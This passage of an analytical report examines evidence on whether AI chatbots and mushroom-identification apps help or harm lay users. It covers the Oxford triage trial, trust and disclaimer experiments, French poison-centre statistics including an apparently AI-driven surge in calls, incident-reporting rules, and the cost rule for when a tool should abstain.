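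The right baseline is what people would have done without advice. If 70% of patients would have gone to hospital on their own, the chatbot in the example raises that to 77%. But among the patients it falsely reassures, the share who go falls from 70% to 10%. So a tool can help people on average while seriously harming the few it falsely reassures.

### The Oxford trial

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots together with their users. Between August and October 2024, they recruited 1,298 UK adults, chosen to resemble the national population, through Prolific, a website that pays research participants.

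Each participant read a scenario written as if it were happening to them. The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed around the brain). The scenarios included irrelevant details about lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to work out what mattered. They then chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the best course of action. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, had listed the relevant conditions.

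The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group supplied 600 answers, with no more than two from any one person.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using the models, which implies a success rate of a little under half. It was also better at naming the most serious conditions. The groups did not differ significantly in how often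 they chose the right action. Overall, participants chose it 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

For safety, choosing the right action matters more than naming the illness. The gap between the models alone and the people using them was much smaller for this choice, partly because the models were not very good at it themselves. Llama 3 alone was right 48.8% of the time, not significantly better than the people who used it. Participants in all four groups also tended to underestimate the urgency, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. GPT-4o's users leaned slightly more towards urgent care than the control group did, but the researchers did not consider the difference significant.

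### Where the exchange broke down

Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of their conversations, far less often than when they were given the full scenario. Participants then left the relevant condition out of their final answer about half the time. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were relevant, so they were barely better than chance at picking the relevant ones.

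Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and more symptoms came up later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the user supplied more details. One recommended the Australian emergency number to someone in Britain. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could answer. One participant explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

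Two participants given the same brain bleed scenario received opposite advice from GPT-4o, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report. One described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and eyes that hurt in the light, and GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and advised rest in a dark room. The other reported the same symptoms but added that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and GPT-4o told that person to go to the emergency room. Bean said that "very small words make very big differences". The added words matter medically because a sudden, extreme headache is the classic sign of such a bleed. But a doctor who heard the first message would have asked how the headache began, and GPT-4o did not.

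Doctors learn to take a history because patients don't know which facts matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. The paper argues that most LLM evaluations skip the history-taking and start with a question someone has already organized.

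Simulated patients cost less than recruiting people, and several of the vignette studies described earlier used them, but they would not have predicted Bean and colleagues' results with real participants. When GPT-4o played the participants, the simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more than the real ones did. They also struggled with different scenarios than people did. Scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions predicted users' results no better. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%.

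### Old models and imagined patients

OpenAI told the New York Times that it had retired the model used in the trial and that its current models were much better at answering health questions and roughly six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. That improvement is relevant, but a sixfold increase from a very low rate could still leave most necessary questions unasked. Better models alone would not necessarily have helped in 2024, because the models could already identify nearly all the conditions. Bean and colleagues call their results a lower bound on performance and say it is unclear whether newer models would narrow or widen the gap with real users.

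Ethan Goh of Stanford University pointed out that people may talk differently about their own health than about an invented case. The direction of this bias is hard to guess. A person in pain can answer questions that a scenario does not cover, and has more reason to persist than a participant paid £2.25. But they may also be frightened, confused or inclined to play down their symptoms.

No replication with current models seems to have appeared by early December 2026. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) used the trial's published conversations only to rate the models' manner in the longest dialogues from two scenarios. In a study at one hospital, Google's chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients while physicians watched. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), the physicians never had to stop a conversation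 on the safety grounds they had set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. By the rule of three, no such stops in 98 conversations is compatible with a true rate of 3%. The study had no comparison group, and people in a clinic have already decided to seek care, so it could not show whether a chatbot would have led any of them to stay home.

Ranji concludes from the trial and the ChatGPT Health study that patients should not currently use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage. The trial gives only weak support for the advice on triage, because people who searched the web instead were no better at judging urgency.

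### Following right advice and rejecting wrong advice

Trust in a tool is appropriate when people follow its correct advice and reject its wrong advice, so an experiment needs to measure more than how much people trust the tool.

| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User follows it | Appropriate trust | Over-reliance |
| User rejects it | Under-reliance | Appropriate trust |

Someone who always follows a 90% accurate tool will be right 90% of the time but will also follow all its misses. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this, so researchers need a separate rate for each column. The usual method is to ask people for their own judgement, show them the advice and ask again. Researchers can then measure how often people take up right advice when their first answer was wrong, and how often wrong advice misleads them when their first answer was right. For safety advice, the experimenter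 should also separate false reassurance from false alarms. The results would then give estimates of *a* and *b* in the formula for combined sensitivity.

*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this method with 600 laypeople in Germany. Each read one of 27 cases that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care, and chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or the symptom checker Ada and chose again. The researchers had obtained the advice beforehand from the full case, so participants could not leave out a symptom.

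Among people who started with the right answer and then saw wrong advice, 8 of 29 gave up the right answer with Ada (28%) and 14 of 36 did with ChatGPT (39%). The groups are so small that chance could explain the difference. The figures for people who switched to the right answer after seeing right advice are harder to use because they are inconsistent. The paper reports that 63 of 170 people (37%) switched with Ada, but only about 141 people in the Ada group had started with a wrong answer. For ChatGPT, it reports 38 of 52 as 57%, but the correct percentage is 73%.

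Overall accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada and did not change with ChatGPT. Ada's advantage came mainly from cases that needed only self-care, where using it led people to decide against unnecessary visits, but the results look different for emergencies.

| | Emergencies recognised before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 63.6% | 81.8% |
| ChatGPT | 68.2% | 90.9% |

The right-hand column directly measures combined sensitivity, at least for what people said they would do. ChatGPT did at least as well as Ada, but neither improvement was statistically significant. Judging by the percentages, each group seems to have had only 22 people, who probably saw just two different emergencies between them. The ChatGPT version dates from March 2024, so the result is mainly useful for showing that a tool can leave overall accuracy unchanged while possibly reducing the most dangerous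 errors.

Interviews with 24 other people suggest one reason wrong reassurance may not always convince people. Several decided to see a doctor quickly when the advice contradicted their own view or overwhelmed them with possibilities. One was sure that a problem was not urgent until ChatGPT listed the worst possible diagnoses first.

### Whether people can recognise wrong advice

Users need some sign that advice is wrong before they can reject it. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, looked for such a sign in answers from GPT-3, a much older model. Four physicians graded its answers to 150 questions from a telemedicine site. The researchers then showed laypeople a selection of these answers, mixed with answers by doctors on the site, without saying which was which.

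Participants called 95% of the accurate AI answers valid, 87% of the less accurate ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. They were about as willing to follow the less accurate answers as any others. The 8-point gap between the two kinds of AI answers suggests that participants noticed very little of the inaccuracy the physicians had found. But "less accurate" included answers that most physicians had marked only as "maybe" accurate, so many may have been incomplete rather than dangerous. Current models make fewer errors but write more fluently, so there is little reason to think that their remaining errors are easier for a layperson to spot.

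People may be warier of advice when they know it comes from a machine. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a 2026 review, cites experiments in which people were less willing to follow a chatbot than a physician. According to the review, this research mostly measures intentions, not whether people followed the advice or sought care. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) reports a survey in which 63 people had used chatbots for health information; 30 of them said they had followed the advice and 12 said they had cross-checked it. Both rates were lower than for search engines and health websites, so chatbot users seemed more cautious about acting on the advice but also less likely to check it.

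Most people lack the knowledge to check advice about mushrooms. The 747 laypeople in the German study described earlier, *Low fungal knowledge and limited identification skills*, could name few local species and correctly judged the edibility of only 36% of the mushrooms they saw in photographs. "Don't know" counted as a failure, and participants gave that answer about half the time. When they did judge an inedible or poisonous mushroom, they were right 71% of the time and called it edible the other 29%.

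Only 11% of them were wrong or unsure about the fly agaric, but 68% were wrong or unsure about the death cap, where a mistake is more dangerous. (Two thirds judged the death cap edible according to the paper's discussion, but according to its results this figure includes people who were unsure.) If an app called a death cap edible, at most about a third of these people would have known enough to object. Setting *b* at 32% in the earlier example raises the combined sensitivity only from 76.5% to 77.6%. Experienced collectors did better than others, and a real specimen would have given more clues than a photograph.

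### Giving mushroom pickers something to check

An app could show the missing evidence along with its verdict. Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, tested this with 410 people on a virtual mushroom hunt. A fictitious app called Forestly listed the most likely species, with a percentage for each and whether it was edible. The researchers deliberately used software that made some mistakes. For some participants, the app also showed the most similar photographs from its training data and highlighted the parts of the picture that had influenced its answer. Some received a general lesson on how such software works.

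The explanations helped people make more correct decisions, but the lesson had no significant effect. The team dropped the lesson and repeated the test at an Austrian arts festival, where visitors searched an artificial forest for model mushrooms, according to their account of the project, *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence improves human decision-making* (2023) reports results for 328 of these visitors, who again made better decisions with the explanations.

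*Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024) compared the types of explanation separately in a further experiment with 501 people and found that similar photographs helped most. The explanations worked best when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong answer or trust a right one. If the app identifies a specimen as a parasol mushroom and the matching photographs look nothing like it, a beginner can see the problem without knowing any mycology. With a close look-alike, though, the photographs will match well and make the mistake more convincing. The main measure in these experiments was the share of correct decisions, which gives picking a poisonous mushroom the same weight as leaving an edible one behind.

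### Uncertainty in words and numbers

An answer can also include a statement of confidence, and the wording seems to matter. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes earlier research in which answers beginning "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on a model when it was wrong. The impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective.

In one experiment, 192 people answered eight difficult medical questions with an AI's help. Four of the AI's answers were right and four were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. Another saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a third saw a score for each step of the argument, and a fourth saw individual words shaded according to the model's uncertainty about each. Participants could search the web or follow links before deciding.

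None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often. The single score did not change agreement but made people less confident in their own answers. Scores for each step had the same effect on confidence and also made people check outside sources less. They apparently treated the scores as a substitute for checking, which is risky because the scores came from the model itself, and models are often confident when they are wrong. The chatbots in the psychiatric triage test, for example, expressed high confidence in every emergency they missed. (Scores that do match the true error rate have another use, which is to decide when a tool should give no verdict at all.)

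People can misuse even an accurate probability if they apply the wrong threshold. One person Kopka and colleagues interviewed saw that Ada gave a broken ankle as the cause in 4 out of 100 people with those symptoms, and decided to "go with the most likely" explanation. That may be reasonable for a minor injury, but a user who applies the same rule to a 4% chance of a heart attack is using a decision threshold of about 50%, which is far too high given the harm from missing a heart attack. A plain instruction to go to hospital avoids this mistake because the developer has already compared the probability with a threshold.

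### What disclaimers do to trust

Most chatbots display a standing notice such as "AI can make mistakes". In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether more detailed warnings work better. They randomly assigned 500 people to see either a generic disclaimer or a series of cards about the risks of language models. Some cards described the risks in general and others applied them to health, with or without an explanation of how the risks arise. All participants then read the same five sample conversations and answered questions about trust.

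The cards reduced trust by about half a standard deviation, and the health-specific versions reduced it further. The researchers had also hoped the cards would make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot, but they did not. Confidence was higher with the cards than with the disclaimer among people who knew more about AI, but lower among people who do not enjoy analytical thinking. Higher confidence does not show that people became better at telling good advice from bad, which the experiment did not test.

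A general loss of trust can make a good tool less protective. Suppose a disclaimer makes users of the 95% sensitive chatbot more sceptical of everything it says, so that the share who act on a correct warning (*a*) falls from 80% to 70% and the share who see a doctor despite a false "safe" (*b*) rises from 10% to 20%. Combined sensitivity drops from 77% to 68%. Correct warnings are 19 times as common as misses, so *b* must rise by 19 percentage points to offset each point lost from *a*. For a tool that misses half of all dangers, a one-point rise would be enough.

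It would make more sense to attach the caution only to "safe" verdicts. A message such as "This looks edible, but never eat a mushroom based on a photograph" could raise *b* without giving users a reason to ignore warnings. This idea still needs its own test, because Zhou and colleagues' cards came before the conversations and applied to all advice. Users would also soon learn to skip the caution if it appeared under every harmless mushroom.

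### When errors become rare

Users may be least prepared for the mistakes of a very good tool. A forager who eats mushrooms based on 30 "safe" verdicts a season will get a wrong one about every six seasons with tool A, and about every 38 with tool B. Someone who checks each of B's verdicts in a field guide could forage for a lifetime without finding an error. It is natural to stop checking, and a fatal verdict looks the same as the hundreds of correct ones before it.

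The experiments described above cannot test this well, because their tools were wrong too often. Half of the answers in Villavicencio and colleagues' study were wrong, and Ada gave the right advice in only 19 of Kopka and colleagues' 27 cases. A proper test would give people a long run of correct verdicts before a dangerous one, and compare them with people who had already seen the tool fail. Some indirect support comes from the scores that reduced fact-checking, which show that a reassuring display can replace a check, and from research cited by Zhou and colleagues in which certification labels raised trust in AI and reduced vigilance. But blind obedience was not the main problem in the Oxford trial, where participants often ignored correct suggestions, or in Kopka and colleagues' study, where about three quarters or more of participants kept their first answer whatever the advice.

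A more accurate tool may still be safer even if it makes users complacent. If *m* is the share of "safe" verdicts that are wrong and *d* is the share of those errors that users notice, the share of "safe" verdicts that do harm is *m*(1 − *d*). A tool that makes half as many errors is therefore more dangerous only if its users miss more than twice as large a share of them.

Most people would lose little protection if they stopped checking an app's advice. At least 68% of the German participants would have been unable to correct an app that called a death cap edible. If all the participants stopped checking, that share would rise to 100%, so any app that reduced such errors by more than a third would still leave them safer. But an expert who notices 95% of an app's errors would miss 20 times as many if they stopped checking.

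This comparison assumes that people eat the same number of wild mushrooms with either app. In the German survey, 45% had collected mushrooms, and another 34% said a lack of knowledge had kept them from doing so. If a convincing app persuaded that entire 34% to start, there would be about 75% more foragers, and the new ones would be the least able to notice a mistake.

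## Poison-centre records and reported incidents

Most of the evidence so far comes from photographs, volunteers and invented patients. Poison centres and hospitals see people who ate the mushroom, but they seldom learn what an app or chatbot told the person beforehand. Their records can show that people have been harmed, and sometimes that a tool was involved, but they are much weaker evidence of how often a tool causes harm.

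### French mushroom poisonings in autumn 2026

The Bordeaux poison centre recorded 211 mushroom poisonings in the Nouvelle-Aquitaine region in October 2026, compared with 74 in October 2025. Leduc (2026) reports these figures in *Cueillette de champignons*, under a headline blaming AI for the surge. The head of the centre, Magali Labadie, wants foragers to stop using apps to check what they have picked. But Leduc doesn't report how many of the 211 patients had used an app.

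Anses, the French health and safety agency, counted nearly 500 poisonings nationwide in September and more than 200 in the first part of October, according to Service-Public's *Mushroom picking* (2026), a government information page. The page repeats the agency's advice not to eat mushrooms identified only by a phone app. It also reports that poison centres had traced some confusions between species to wrong answers from apps, but again gives no number. The advice predates today's chatbots, since the health ministry was already recommending against the apps in 2019, according to a government reply published by the Assemblée nationale.

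For apps to explain the whole increase at Bordeaux, they would have to have caused 137 of the 211 cases, or 65%. Anses' *Surveillance saisonnière des intoxications accidentelles par des champignons en France métropolitaine* (2023) covers an earlier season, July to December 2022. Of the 660 meals for which the poison centres knew whether and how the foragers had tried to identify their mushrooms, 19 involved an app, or just under 3%. App use has surely grown since then, and people can now also show a mushroom to a general chatbot. But even if every app user had received a wrong answer, the share would have to be about 22 times as high to account for the rise.

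### How much the season explains

Mushrooms need moisture and mild temperatures, so the number of poisonings swings widely from year to year. Anses gives the following counts for France.

| Year | Poisonings in September | Poisonings in October | Severe cases, July–December | Deaths, July–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 38 | 271 | 11 | 0 |
| 2017 | 493 | 529 | 41 | 2 |
| 2018 | 221 | 293 | 24 | 1 |
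| 2019 | 124 | 1,157 | 27 | 3 |
| 2020 | 195 | 764 | 34 | 5 |
| 2021 | 132 | 603 | 41 | 4 |
| 2022 | 380 | 1,018 | 37 | 2 |

The October figure almost quadrupled between 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT was released, and this was a larger increase than at Bordeaux. September 2026 had nearly 500 cases, about as many as September 2017. It had more than September 2025, since Anses' *Mushroom picking* (2025) counted only about 500 cases from 1 July to late September that year.

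Bordeaux's figure for October 2025 may also have been unusually low. Nouvelle-Aquitaine accounted for 16.9% of the meals behind the 2022 poisonings, more than any other region. If it had the same share of the cases in October 2022, it had about 172. Food Safety News' *Hundreds poisoned by mushrooms in France* (2025) gives a national figure of 715 for October 2024, which would put the region at about 121. These estimates are rough because the regional share will vary with local rainfall. Still, 211 is only about a fifth above the estimate for 2022, but nearly three times the count for 2025.

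Poisonings also rose in August 2023, to twice the level of August 2022, and Euronews (2023) attributed the rise to rain that had brought the picking season forward. August 2022 was a low baseline, though, because the summer was very hot and dry in France and the poison centres recorded only 33 cases that month. Neither Leduc nor Service-Public describes the growing conditions of autumn 2026, so the weather remains a plausible but untested explanation. Researchers could test it by comparing poisonings with the quantity of mushrooms that mycological societies recorded in the same weeks. If poisonings rose much more than mushrooms did, the difference would need another explanation, and apps would be one candidate.

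Many mushroom poisonings do not involve a wrong identification. In 2022, expert mycologists identified the mushrooms from photographs for 377 of the meals that made people ill, and found only edible species in 202 of them (54%). (The report's summary reverses this majority, but its detailed counts are clear.) In 2024, according to Food Safety News, people had cooked the mushrooms for less than 20 minutes in more than three quarters of the meals for which the method was known, and had eaten them raw in 9%. Other poisonings involve neither foraging nor an identification app. A 27-year-old woman died in Montpellier on 3 November 2026 after eating morels from a shop, according to Allo Docteurs' *Une femme de 27 ans meurt après avoir consommé des morilles* (2026).

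### Thirty people who had used an app

The 19 meals of app-checked mushrooms in 2022 made 30 people ill. The poison centres tried to find out the app's answer and the mushroom's true identity, but they had both for only three meals.

| What the poison centres knew | Meals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The app's answer and the true species | 3 | App wrongly named an edible species for 2, and was right about 1 |
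| The true species only | 5 | Mushrooms poisonous for 3 |
| The app's answer only | 2 | App named an edible species for both |
| Neither | 9 | – |

Two of the 19 meals are therefore confirmed false negatives. In one, the app identified a poisonous *Lepiota* as a parasol mushroom, and in the other, a livid entoloma as a fairy ring mushroom. In the third fully documented meal, the app correctly identified a clouded funnel, which is edible only when well cooked, but the people who ate it fell ill even so. The number of false negatives could be as high as 16 if the app was wrong in every case where the evidence doesn't rule that out.

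Anses also reports that only six people had used an app before their poisoning in 2021. The number rose fivefold in 2022, but this may be because the poison centres had begun to ask how people identified their mushrooms. Anses introduced a questionnaire on this in mid-October 2022, because the standard medical file had no place for the information, and staff reread the earlier files to fill in the gaps. Total poisonings also rose by 44%.

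News reports can make such figures seem more conclusive. The Connexion (2023) wrote that apps were "implicated in 30 of these poisonings and in two cases people died", which implies that apps killed two people. Two people died that season with symptoms of death cap poisoning, but the underlying report connects neither death with an app. Both people believed they were eating edible field mushrooms or a closely related species, one had received the mushrooms from a friend, and no photographs of the mushrooms survived.

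In each case, doctors use a five-level scale from "none" to "very likely" to rate how strongly the evidence suggests that the mushrooms caused the symptoms. The poison centres have no scale for whether the person would have eaten the mushrooms without the app. For three quarters of the 660 meals, the foragers had not tried to identify their mushrooms by any of the listed means. Without a phone, some of the app users might also have eaten their mushrooms without trying to identify them.

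### The people who never call

Pharmacists had checked the mushrooms before 31 of the 2022 meals, and apps before 19. French foragers have long taken their baskets to pharmacies, so pharmacists may see far more mushrooms, and the higher count doesn't show that they are more dangerous. To compare the two risks, we would need to know how many meals each had approved, including those that caused no harm. Nobody collects that number for pharmacists. App developers could count the photographs they receive, but they don't know which mushrooms people ate.

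A cheaper solution is a case-control study, the usual design for finding the causes of rare diseases. Researchers could interview foragers from the same regions and weeks who had not fallen ill, and find out how many had used an app. In 2022, people had used an app before 19 of the poisoned meals, or 2.9%. If foragers had used one before 1% of ordinary foraged meals, the odds of a poisoning would have been about three times as high with an app as without one. If the share was 10%, the odds would have been about a quarter as high, which could mean that apps prevent poisonings or that careful people are more likely to use them.

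Poison centres also hear about only some of the people who come to harm. Anses' *Rapport d'activité Toxicovigilance 2025* (2026) shows that the centres took 6,022 calls about wasp, bee and hornet stings between 2014 and 2023, while emergency departments recorded 179,141 visits, about 30 for every call. The ratio for mushrooms may be very different, since a doctor who suspects a death cap has good reason to ring a toxicologist. But a family may never ring anyone about a night of vomiting, so the records miss most of an app's milder mistakes.

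The agency is planning to study the carbon monoxide poisonings of 2023 according to whether the home had a detector and whether the alarm went off. A study of mushroom poisonings could follow the same model, recording whether the person had an app and whether it gave a warning. Both studies would leave out the people the device had saved, because someone who leaves the house when the alarm sounds, or throws away the mushroom, has no poisoning to report.

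### Individual cases

A single well-documented case can establish that a tool contributed to an injury, but it can't show how often this happens. In July 2026, a family of three in Guizhou, China, fell ill after an AI tool had called their wild mushrooms "non-toxic". This case comes close to establishing that the tool contributed, because the order of events makes its influence believable. But the report by 张 does not name the tool or the species, or say how the three recovered. Without the species, readers can't tell whether the tool mistook a poisonous mushroom for an edible one or the family undercooked a mushroom that the tool had identified correctly.

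Doctors have also published cases of chatbots giving bad health advice. In *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (2024), Saenger and colleagues describe a man who developed visual symptoms after a heart procedure. He relied on ChatGPT to assess them and put off going to hospital, where doctors diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack. The written-case tests are meant to measure this kind of false reassurance. The man could explain why he had waited, which poison-centre statistics can't show, but he might have waited even without ChatGPT.

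In *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk report on a 60-year-old man who had replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. The doctors never saw his conversation and could only infer from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide but no specific health warning. That makes the man's account more credible, but he may have asked about something else, such as cleaning, where bromide can be a reasonable substitute for chloride.

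Such details matter because a chatbot's answer depends on the wording, the earlier conversation and sometimes chance, and companies replace their models every few months. A tester who repeats the question later may get the right answer from a model the patient never used. Both of these cases involved models that OpenAI has long since replaced, so they show that the harm is possible but not how likely it is with a current model. Published cases are also skewed, because a doctor has little reason to write up a patient whom a chatbot rightly told to stay at home.

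### Calls up by as much as 140%

In 2026 the French poison centres also saw the opposite failure. *Manger du moisi, c'est grave?* (Noovo Info, 2026), a report by the news agency AFP, describes callers who asked whether they could eat a yogurt a day past its date or a salad that had had a slug in it. *Pourquoi les centres antipoison sont submergés d'appels depuis plusieurs mois ?* (Korvaul, 2026) gives some later figures.

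| Poison centre | Increase in calls, July–August 2026 | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| Marseille | 78% | 140% |
| Bordeaux | 51% | – |
| Lyon | 33% | – |
| Toulouse | 22% | 250–300 calls a day, up from about 100 |

The Paris centre reported increases that peaked at more than 100%. The 140% increase at the Marseille centre is the highest figure, not the national average. AFP quotes that centre's director as saying calls had "recently" reached that level, whereas Korvaul describes it as a daily peak.

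Jérôme Langrand, who heads the Paris centre, dates the surge to 23 July, when Google introduced its AI Overviews in France. These short machine-written answers appear above the ordinary search results. At least half of his callers say they have consulted Google or ChatGPT. Some apologise for calling about something that seems harmless to them, and explain that the AI frightened them and gave them the number.

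This is better evidence of a cause than the mushroom figures. The increase began at about the same time in several cities, and callers gave the reason. The numbers also roughly fit, because if calls have doubled and half of the callers mention these tools, there are about as many such callers as additional calls. Mushrooms can't account for the increase. Nearly 500 poisonings in September is about two a day for each of the eight centres, while Toulouse alone was taking 150 to 200 more calls a day than usual.

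The evidence still has gaps. "Google" could mean an ordinary search result, and people looked up their symptoms before July as well. Neither article reports what share of callers mentioned a search engine or chatbot in earlier years, how many of the additional calls were trivial, or the exact wording of any answer a caller had seen. Korvaul writes that developers programme their chatbots to send people to an emergency line because they want to avoid legal liability, but cites no developer or document.

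Some of the additional callers may have needed help, and a tool that prompted them to call helped them. To measure the false alarm rate, a centre could take a random sample of calls from people who mention AI, record whether each exposure was dangerous, and ask for a screenshot. The centres already enter every call in a database, so most of the work would be adding two or three fields.

### What a needless call does to an emergency

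The Marseille centre has a single telephone line for the public and doctors, so an intensive care doctor who needs an antidote for a patient in a coma may have to wait behind a caller asking about an expired yogurt. Katharina von Fabeck, who runs the centre, told AFP that it receives 40 calls an hour between 18:30 and 22:00, and that at night one person answers them all. Waits used to be short, and she fears that longer ones could have serious consequences for patients in danger of dying. She did not cite a patient who had already been harmed by a delay.

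Waiting times rise much faster than the number of calls. For one person who answers μ calls an hour on average, while λ calls an hour arrive at random, the standard formula for the average wait is

$$W = \frac{\lambda}{\mu(\mu-\lambda)}$$

If a call takes five minutes on average (μ = 12) and four calls an hour used to come in at night, the average wait was 2.5 minutes. A 140% increase raises the rate to 9.6 calls an hour and the average wait to 20 minutes. The five minutes and the four calls are assumptions, and a centre that can put doctors at the head of the queue would keep their waits much shorter. But the calculation shows how false alarms that barely inconvenience the people who call can make others wait much longer.

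The staff are also wearing out. At the Paris centre, two doctors have stopped doing shifts despite help from medical and pharmacy students, and some staff in Marseille are thinking of leaving. On 14 October, the association of French poison centres asked the health ministry for another €2 million a year, and the ministry told AFP that it was studying solutions. The centres are considering a recorded message asking callers without symptoms to ring back during office hours. Belgian poison centres have rewritten their website, perhaps hoping that AI tools will pick up better answers from it, but it is too early to tell whether that has worked. A doctor wrote to Google, Mistral AI and the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude asking for better answers but had received no reply by late November.

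The surge may have distorted the mushroom figures. If AI answers now prompt people with a mild stomach ache to contact the poison centre, recorded poisonings will rise even if no more people eat poisonous mushrooms. If mushroom reports at Bordeaux had risen by 51%, as its calls did in the summer, the October count would have gone from 74 to about 112, which would explain 38 of the 137 additional cases. Severe cases provide a check, because people with liver failure reach a hospital whatever advice an AI gives them. If severe cases rose as steeply as mild ones in autumn 2026, more people were eating dangerous mushrooms. The report on the 2022 season came out the following July, so the equivalent figures for 2026 may not be available before summer 2027.

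### Who has to report an incident

Medical device manufacturers must by law report serious incidents. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, they must inform the authorities within ten days of learning of a death that their device may have caused. In the United States, they have 30 days to tell the FDA about a death or serious injury to which their device may have contributed. US hospitals must also report deaths, and patients can report voluntarily. The EU definition of a serious incident includes indirect harm, which is essential for diagnostic tools. A skin app that rates a melanoma as low risk does not injure the patient directly, but it may delay treatment by months.

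These duties apply only to medical devices, and in both places a product's status depends largely on the purpose its maker intends. Skin cancer apps with a CE mark are covered. A mushroom app generally is not, because its stated purpose is to identify fungi, not to diagnose or prevent disease, even though a mistake can destroy the user's liver. General chatbots are usually not covered either, because their makers state that they are not meant for diagnosis. The position is less clear in the United States, because the FDA enforces its rules against only some of the software that advises patients.

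The EU's AI Act separately requires companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health, to the European Commission's AI Office. This requirement could cover a fatal answer from a leading chatbot, but not one from a small developer's mushroom app that runs on its own image software.

A company can report only the incidents it hears about, however. A patient whose melanoma is found a year after a "low risk" result may not think to tell the developer, and someone who dies of mushroom poisoning cannot report it. Poison centres are more likely to hear of a mushroom case, but the surveillance system they belong to is designed to find dangerous products and natural toxins. Staff record a death cap as the cause and have no code for the app that labelled it edible. According to Food Safety News, Germany has planned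 a national poisoning register from January 2026, which would be a natural place to add such a code.

The most useful addition to poison-centre records would be the app's answer. Anses already asks foragers to photograph their mushrooms before cooking them, so that an expert can identify the species if somebody falls ill. Taking a screenshot of the app's answer, with the date and the name of the app, would add a few seconds. For the 2022 season, screenshots could have shown what the app answered for the 14 meals where this was unknown.

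## Tools that decline to answer or refer the user to an expert

When a tool's confidence is low, it can abstain from a verdict of "safe" or "dangerous", or it can defer, which means passing the case to a named person or service such as a nurse line. Either can prevent a miss, but only if the user then does something better than follow the verdict the tool would have given.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow's 1957 paper on character recognition and a 1970 paper of his, both cited in *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025), studied machines that may decline to answer. In the simplest version of his rule, both kinds of error carry the same penalty, and declining carries a fraction *c* of that penalty. The machine answers only if one answer has a probability above 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the machine doesn't need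 the exact probability. If *c* is 0.2, it only has to determine whether the probability is above 80%.

Safety advice needs a separate cost for each error. As before, if *p* is the probability of danger, "safe" has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$ and "dangerous" one of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. Comparing each with $C_A$, the cost of abstaining whatever the truth turns out to be, gives the rule:

$$\text{say "safe" if } p < \frac{C_A}{C_{FN}}, \qquad \text{say "dangerous" if } p > 1-\frac{C_A}{C_{FP}}, \qquad \text{otherwise abstain.}$$

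Suppose a symptom checker can refer people to a nurse they can speak to by telephone. An evaluator assigns a penalty of 1,000 to a missed emergency, 10 to a needless trip to hospital and 1 to a nurse call.

| Probability of an emergency | Cost of "it can wait" | Cost of "go to hospital" | Cost of a nurse call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5 | 10.0 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 10.0 | 1 |
| 5% | 50 | 9.5 | 1 |
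| 95% | 950 | 0.5 | 1 |

The tool should refer everyone whose risk is between 0.1% and 90% to the nurse. If it could only tell people to wait or go to hospital, it would send everyone with a risk above about 1% to hospital. The nurse therefore takes over some people the tool would have told to wait and many it would have sent to hospital.

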